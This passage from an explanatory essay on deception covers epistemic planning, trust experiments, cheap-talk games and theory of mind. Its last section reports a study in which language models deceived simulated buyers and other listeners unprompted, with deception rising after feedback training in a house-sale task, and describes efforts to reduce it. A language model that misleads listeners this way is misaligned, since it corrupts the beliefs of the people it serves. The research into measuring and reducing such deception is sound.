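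Later work has concentrated on speed. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) uses graph neural networks, machine-learning systems for data made up of points and links, to get better heuristics. An epistemic model has this form, with worlds as points and arrows as links. A faster search would help a deceiver plan, but the deceiver would still need the right model of the hearer.

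### What a planner can and cannot decide

Bolander and Andersen prove that epistemic planning with several agents is undecidable, which means that no program, however long it runs, can correctly determine for every task whether a plan exists. They prove this by encoding computer programs as planning tasks. The worlds of an epistemic model represent the cells of the computer's memory tape, the actions represent its steps, and the goal is for the computer to stop. A program that could decide every planning task could therefore decide whether any computation ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

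The difficulty is that beliefs about beliefs can nest ever deeper. In one of Bolander and Andersen's examples, three colleagues share a car, and one of them has left the lights on and flattened the battery. He can tell the second colleague about the lights, tell the third, or switch them off, but the other two can't always tell which he has done. If he tells the second and then the third, the third knows that the second knows about the battery, but the second doesn't know that the third knows this. Each further pair of messages adds another layer. The models keep growing, so the search may never run out of new situations to examine.

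Planning with only one agent is decidable because there are finitely many essentially different models, and a search can go through them all. For tasks with several agents, *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, 2015) finds decidable cases by restricting the actions. Each restriction removes something a deceiver might need. Bolander summarises the paper's results and related ones in a talk with the same title.

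| Restriction | Is planning decidable? | What a deceiver loses |
|---|---|---|
| There is only one agent | Yes | The hearer's beliefs have to be plain facts about him, without beliefs about beliefs |
| Actions change only beliefs, and their preconditions mention only facts | Yes, but the memory needed may grow exponentially with the task | No action can depend on what anyone believes |
| Actions may also change facts, but their preconditions still mention only facts | Yes, but the known bound on the resources needed is astronomically large | No action can depend on what anyone believes |

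The planning problem is much easier than the general case when actions change only beliefs, preconditions mention only facts, and the events in each action model form a chain, as in the private text to Ben. It is then NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

Banning preconditions about beliefs seriously restricts a theory of lying, because a lie has such a precondition. The arrows in the two-road example also depend on what Ben believes, and a standard action model would have to express that dependence in its preconditions. Anna could avoid this by treating "Ben trusts Anna" as a basic fact, but then the remark about the tyre would change a fact, which puts the task in the last row of the table. She would also have to add a fact for each higher-order belief that might matter, such as whether Ben knows that she knows he distrusts her.

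A simpler restriction limits the number of steps. Only finitely many plans have at most five steps, so a computer can check them all, even if the actions depend on beliefs. This search will miss any deception that needs more steps, but a speaker rarely gets to say much before the hearer acts. Running time is therefore a bigger obstacle than undecidability for a deceiver like Anna, and a mistake about what Ben believes matters more than either.

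## What experiments show about the disagreements

Anna can plan only if she knows how Ben reacts to what he hears, and the logics describe several kinds of hearer who react differently. Experiments can test which of these hearers resembles real people. The evidence is uneven, partly because experimenters can see what people say and choose but have to infer what they believe.

### Accepting by default

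The credulous, sceptical and revising hearers all believe a claim if they have no opinion about it. Psychologists attribute a similar habit to real people, a truth default that leads them to believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. Research on lie detection fits this view. Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge (2020), in *Editors’ Review and Introduction*, report that both experts and amateurs recognise lies only slightly more often than chance. In laboratory experiments, liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly that observers have few cues to tell them apart.

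Poor lie detection doesn't prove that people believe by default. If half the statements in a test are lies, someone who believes everything scores 50%, but so does someone who believes nothing or tosses a coin. To tell them apart, researchers have to count how often people judge a statement to be true, as well as how often they are right. Believing by default is also usually accurate when lies are rare. If one statement in ten is a lie, someone who believes every statement will be right 90% of the time.

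People lie much more often when lying benefits them. Adults report telling one or two lies a day, many of them polite ones about feelings and opinions. In economic games where a lie benefits the speaker and nobody can detect it, van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe it as quite normal for 36% to 44% of all messages to be lies. A hearer who was as trusting in such a game as in everyday life would often be deceived.

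This evidence supports what the three hearers have in common, but it doesn't favour any one of them. The hearers differ only when a claim contradicts something they already believe, and people judging a stranger's story usually have no prior beliefs about it. A better test would be to give people a well-founded belief, contradict it, and see whether they change their minds.

### Honest messages that build trust

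A speaker may not need to earn people's trust before she lies if they believe by default, but she does if they keep track of how often she has been right. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025) presents a computational model of this process, tested on data from an online experiment. In the model, deception requires a false signal and a receiver who trusts the sender enough to accept it. Attempts to deceive easily undermine this trust, but a sender can build it up with true signals and exploit it later. The study calls this *strategic honesty*.

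Poong Oh presented the study at a conference, according to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (NTU, 2025), and also supervised a student project on the same question. *The art of deception* (Hu and Lim, 2024) describes the project in more detail. Hu and Lim gave 1,023 participants 30 arithmetic problems to solve online under time pressure. Each problem had four possible answers, one of which was highlighted. The highlighted answer was correct between 0% and 80% of the time, depending on the source.

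Participants were more likely to accept a signal from a more accurate source. But such a source also sends fewer false signals, so it has fewer chances to deceive. If, for example, a source is right with probability q and participants accept its signals with the same probability, they accept an average of 30 × q × (1 − q) false answers over 30 problems.

| Share of true signals | False signals in 30 problems | False signals accepted |
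|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6 | 4.8 |

On these assumptions, a source that wants to get as many lies accepted as possible should tell the truth half the time. Anna, however, needs only one lie to succeed. She can tell the truth about everything else and lose nothing by it, so the trade-off hardly affects her.

The results favour theories in which trust changes with the speaker's record over those in which it stays fixed. They are also relevant to the S-shaped curve in Chow's logic, under which a speaker with a long good record loses little trust when caught in a lie. If attempts to deceive easily undermine trust even after a long record, the curve underestimates that loss.

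But Hu and Lim's experiment is evidence about receivers, not about speakers who plan ahead. The highlighted answers came from a source with a set accuracy and no goals for participants to consider. Unlike Ben, who can't calculate the day of the viewing, participants could also work out the sums themselves, so someone who chose a highlighted answer may have reached it without trusting the source.

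An experiment can show whether speakers build trust in order to exploit it only if the speakers are human and one round matters more to them than the others. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a patient liar from an honest person. The distinction matters because people differ widely in how much they lie. In a meta-study that van Ditmarsch and colleagues discuss, a small group of participants almost always lied and a much larger group almost never did. This resembles the agent-types approach, in which some sources always lie and others never do. If everyone were in one of these two groups, checking a single statement would almost be enough to decide whether to trust a speaker, but a patient liar would pass that check.

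### When hearers know what the speaker wants

In the flat example, Ben was wrong about Anna's goals. Experimenters can remove this source of error in laboratory games by telling both players exactly what each stands to gain. If players still believe too much, their error must have another cause.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, used this approach to test Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk. Their subjects were mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a sender learned a secret number, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, but the sender earned most if the receiver's choice was higher than it by a fixed amount d. Both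 knew d, and no two people played each other more than once.

When d is 0.5, the sender can do no better than tell the truth. When d is 4, a sender who sees a 3 wants the receiver to choose 7. Their interests then differ so much that in equilibrium the messages carry no information, so the receiver should ignore them and choose 5. Cai and Wang used the correlation between the secret number and the message to measure how much information senders conveyed, and the correlation between the message and the receiver's choice to measure how much receivers relied on the message.

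| Difference d | Number and message: equilibrium | Observed | Message and choice: equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Both correlations fall as the players' interests diverge, as the theory predicts. So people do consider what the speaker wants. This counts against the believed announcement as a general account of hearers, because under that rule even a suspicious Ben accepted Anna's lie. But when interests diverge, senders reveal more than they would in equilibrium, and receivers rely on what senders tell them more than they should. Cai and Wang call this *overcommunication*.

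The 580 rounds with d = 4 show how far receivers discounted what they heard.

| Message | Times sent | Average secret number | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

On hearing "9", the receivers chose 6.6 on average. A credulous receiver would have chosen the number in the message, and one who followed the equilibrium would have chosen 5 every time. The receivers therefore allowed for a good deal of exaggeration, but not quite enough.

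Receivers lost money by trusting senders. They earned 65.8 points per round on average, but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. The messages contained useful information, but receivers used it badly. Senders earned 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium.

Receivers didn't do better with experience. In one session, 32 people played 31 rounds with d = 4 and showed no clear sign of moving towards equilibrium. Receivers earned 67.8 points per round in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six. Receivers also didn't seem to be deferring to senders as experts. When Cai and Wang made senders less well informed by replacing their signal with a random number 10% of the time, receivers relied on their messages about as much as before.

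Later experiments found overcommunication under other conditions. *Cheap Talk Games* reports it among Taiwanese subjects, although their behaviour came closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three secret numbers instead of five. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tests whether people exaggerate only because their message must be a number. Senders who could write in their own words still exaggerated and revealed more than they would in equilibrium.

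These games leave out much of what makes Anna's lie work. In Cai and Wang's session on learning, nobody could earn more than $2.20 in a round, and people may be warier when a flat is at stake. The receivers could also see the sender's interests in a table, whereas Ben has to work out Anna's and gets them wrong.

A hearer who knows the speaker's payoffs may still be wrong about her goals. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) ran games in which the players' interests sometimes conflicted, and found that some senders deceived receivers even when their interests coincided. They attribute this to the senders' dislike of earning less than the receiver. A hearer who had reasoned correctly from the payoffs would have trusted those senders, so strategic hearers need to know what a speaker cares about as well as what she stands to gain.

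### How many steps people reason

Cai and Wang offer two explanations of overcommunication. In the first, most people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe it. More sophisticated senders expect to be believed, so they name the number they want the receiver to choose. With d = 4, such a sender says "7" when the secret number is 3. More sophisticated receivers expect this and subtract 4 from what they hear. Each further level is the best reply to the one before.

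This pattern explains why the average secret number was lower behind the message "5" than behind "3". In 35 of the 80 rounds with the message "5", the secret number was 1, as one would expect if senders add 4 and hope to be believed. Senders who want the receiver to choose a number above 9 can't send that number, which helps explain why "9" made up more than half of all messages.

Cai and Wang assigned about 75% of their subjects to one of these types. A mixture of the types, with some random error, reproduced the average earnings and correlations fairly well. Crawford's model, with its believers and inverters, therefore describes these players better than a theory in which everybody is sophisticated.

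In the second explanation, people know how others behave but don't always choose the best reply. Economists call the resulting pattern a *quantal response equilibrium*, and Cai and Wang found that it also fits the communication in their data well. The same choices therefore support both explanations, but a theory of deception needs to distinguish them. In the first, receivers are deceived because they have false beliefs about senders, whereas in the second their beliefs are correct and they make mistakes in responding.

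Senders' choices are just as ambiguous. Someone who tells the truth may expect to be believed, may expect to be disbelieved and hope to mislead, or may dislike lying. In *Who's the deceiver?*, Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini address this by studying both the message and the beliefs that go with it, in games where players can deceive by telling the truth. An experimenter who recorded only the messages would count Anna's true statement to a distrustful Ben as honest.

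People do seem to dislike lying, and their reluctance to deceive depends on the method. According to *Deceptive Communication*, senders whose interests conflict with the receiver's would rather evade the truth than lie directly, especially if they can tell part of it. This favours theories that represent the speaker's intentions and distinguish ways of carrying them out, as Sakama and colleagues do. It also matches their maxim that half-truths are preferable to lies. But people may prefer half-truths because they feel less guilty about them, which doesn't make half-truths less harmful to the hearer.

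A speaker may also foresee the hearer's suspicion and tell a smaller lie, as the letting agent did when she claimed one other applicant instead of many. An experiment that records only whether people lie would miss this. *Lying and Mistrust in the Continuous Deception Game* (Beck 2020) therefore measures how much people lie and how much they mistrust. In the game, an adviser reports the best amount to invest to an investor but has an incentive to misstate it. The investor earns the most by investing the right amount but has only the adviser's report as a guide.

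### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Anna has to think about what Ben believes in order to lie to him, and about what he believes she believes in order to keep her later remarks consistent with the lie. Psychologists call these abilities first-order and second-order *theory of mind*. In a standard test of second-order theory of mind, a child hears a story and has to say what one character wrongly thinks another character believes.

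Children acquire first-order and second-order theory of mind at different ages, and their lies develop along with these abilities. In a common experiment, an adult asks a child to guess a hidden toy from its sound, tells the child not to peek, leaves the room, and later asks whether the child peeked. Most two-year-olds can't yet lie in such experiments. From about four, when children can pass tests of first-order theory of mind, most can lie but often give themselves away in what they say next. By seven or eight they can keep their story consistent. Second-order theory of mind begins to appear at about six, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that adults still need some effort to use it.

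Memory and self-control also improve over these years, and a child who lies needs memory to keep track of the false story and self-control to hold back the true one. The experiments therefore can't show that second-order beliefs alone explain the difference. Adults, too, seem to lie less when their minds are busy. In one experiment that the review describes, people earned more by reporting higher rolls of a die. Those given a demanding mental task at the same time reported their rolls truthfully, while those given an easier one often exaggerated. But inventing a higher roll hardly requires thinking about the hearer's beliefs, and some researchers now argue that lying is harder than telling the truth only in certain circumstances.

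If second-order reasoning already takes effort, Anna's plan for the two roads is more demanding than it looked. Ben foiled it by realising that Anna knew he distrusted her, which is a second-order belief, and Anna would have needed a third-order belief to anticipate that. Epistemic logic allows beliefs about beliefs to be nested without limit, and idealised reasoners handle any depth equally well. The evidence favours accounts in which people stop after a few steps. It doesn't establish how many, because people who can answer a question about a story may not think to ask it when a colleague mentions the day of a viewing.

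### Language models as speakers and hearers

Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a practical advantage in that the experimenter can set out every relevant fact beforehand and question the hearer after each remark. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had one model talk to another in four situations: a seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two parties bargain over some items.

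In their formal model, the listener assumes that each fact the speaker mentions is as she says with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose Ben thinks Saturday and Sunday equally likely and sets ε at 0.05. When Anna says "Sunday", his confidence in Sunday rises to 95%. If the letting agent then says "Saturday" and he trusts her equally, it falls back to 50%. A credulous, sceptical or revising hearer would not end up undecided in this way. Like them, however, this listener doesn't consider what the speaker wants, and the 1 − ε assumption covers only the facts she mentions.

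Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by its effect on the listener. For each fact, they compare the listener's belief with the truth before and after the conversation. If a house has no garage and the buyer's confidence that it has one rises from 50% to 95%, the belief has moved 45 percentage points further from the truth. They add up these changes and divide by the number of things the speaker said. They call the result *belief misalignment*. It also covers half-truths, which a count of false statements would miss.

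Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.67 with the number of deceptive remarks and 0.61 with the number of false ones. People's idea of deception therefore seems to depend at least partly on what the listener ends up believing, which supports analysing a lie by its effect, as dynamic epistemic logic does.

Another language model judged that the models deceived in about 26% of their turns, even though they had no instruction to do so. Average belief misalignment was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this isn't a rate of lying. Before rescaling, the measure can be negative, because true statements bring the listener closer to the truth. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 means no change, and 0.41 would mean that listeners ended up slightly better informed.

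Developers usually train models on human feedback to make them more helpful and honest. Abdulhai and colleagues report an average deception rate of 43% for models trained this way. On belief misalignment, their six trained models differ little overall from the two untrained ones, averaging 0.41 and 0.43 respectively. The effect of the training varied with the task, as the scores for two sizes of Llama 3.1 show.

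| Task | Smaller model: before | After | Larger model: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Scores rose only for the house viewing, where a seller can gain by hiding a fault. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models can use deception to reach a goal. That is one possible reading, but a model that had only learned to talk like an estate agent might make the same remarks without representing what the buyer believes.

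The researchers then trained the smaller model to avoid misleading the buyer. Belief misalignment fell to 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than in the version trained on human feedback. They say this didn't significantly affect performance, but the average task score fell from 0.53 to 0.40. The result comes from one model on one task. All eight models in the study are several generations old, so its figures are a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

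These results fit best with the accounts that describe a speaker by her effect on a trusting hearer and leave out her intentions. But the experiment's design favored those accounts, because the listeners were not told to be suspicious and another language model estimated what they believed. An experimenter could test for intentions by changing only what the speaker is told about the listener's beliefs. A speaker that plans like Anna should lie to a buyer who trusts it and tell the truth to one who will believe the opposite of what it says.
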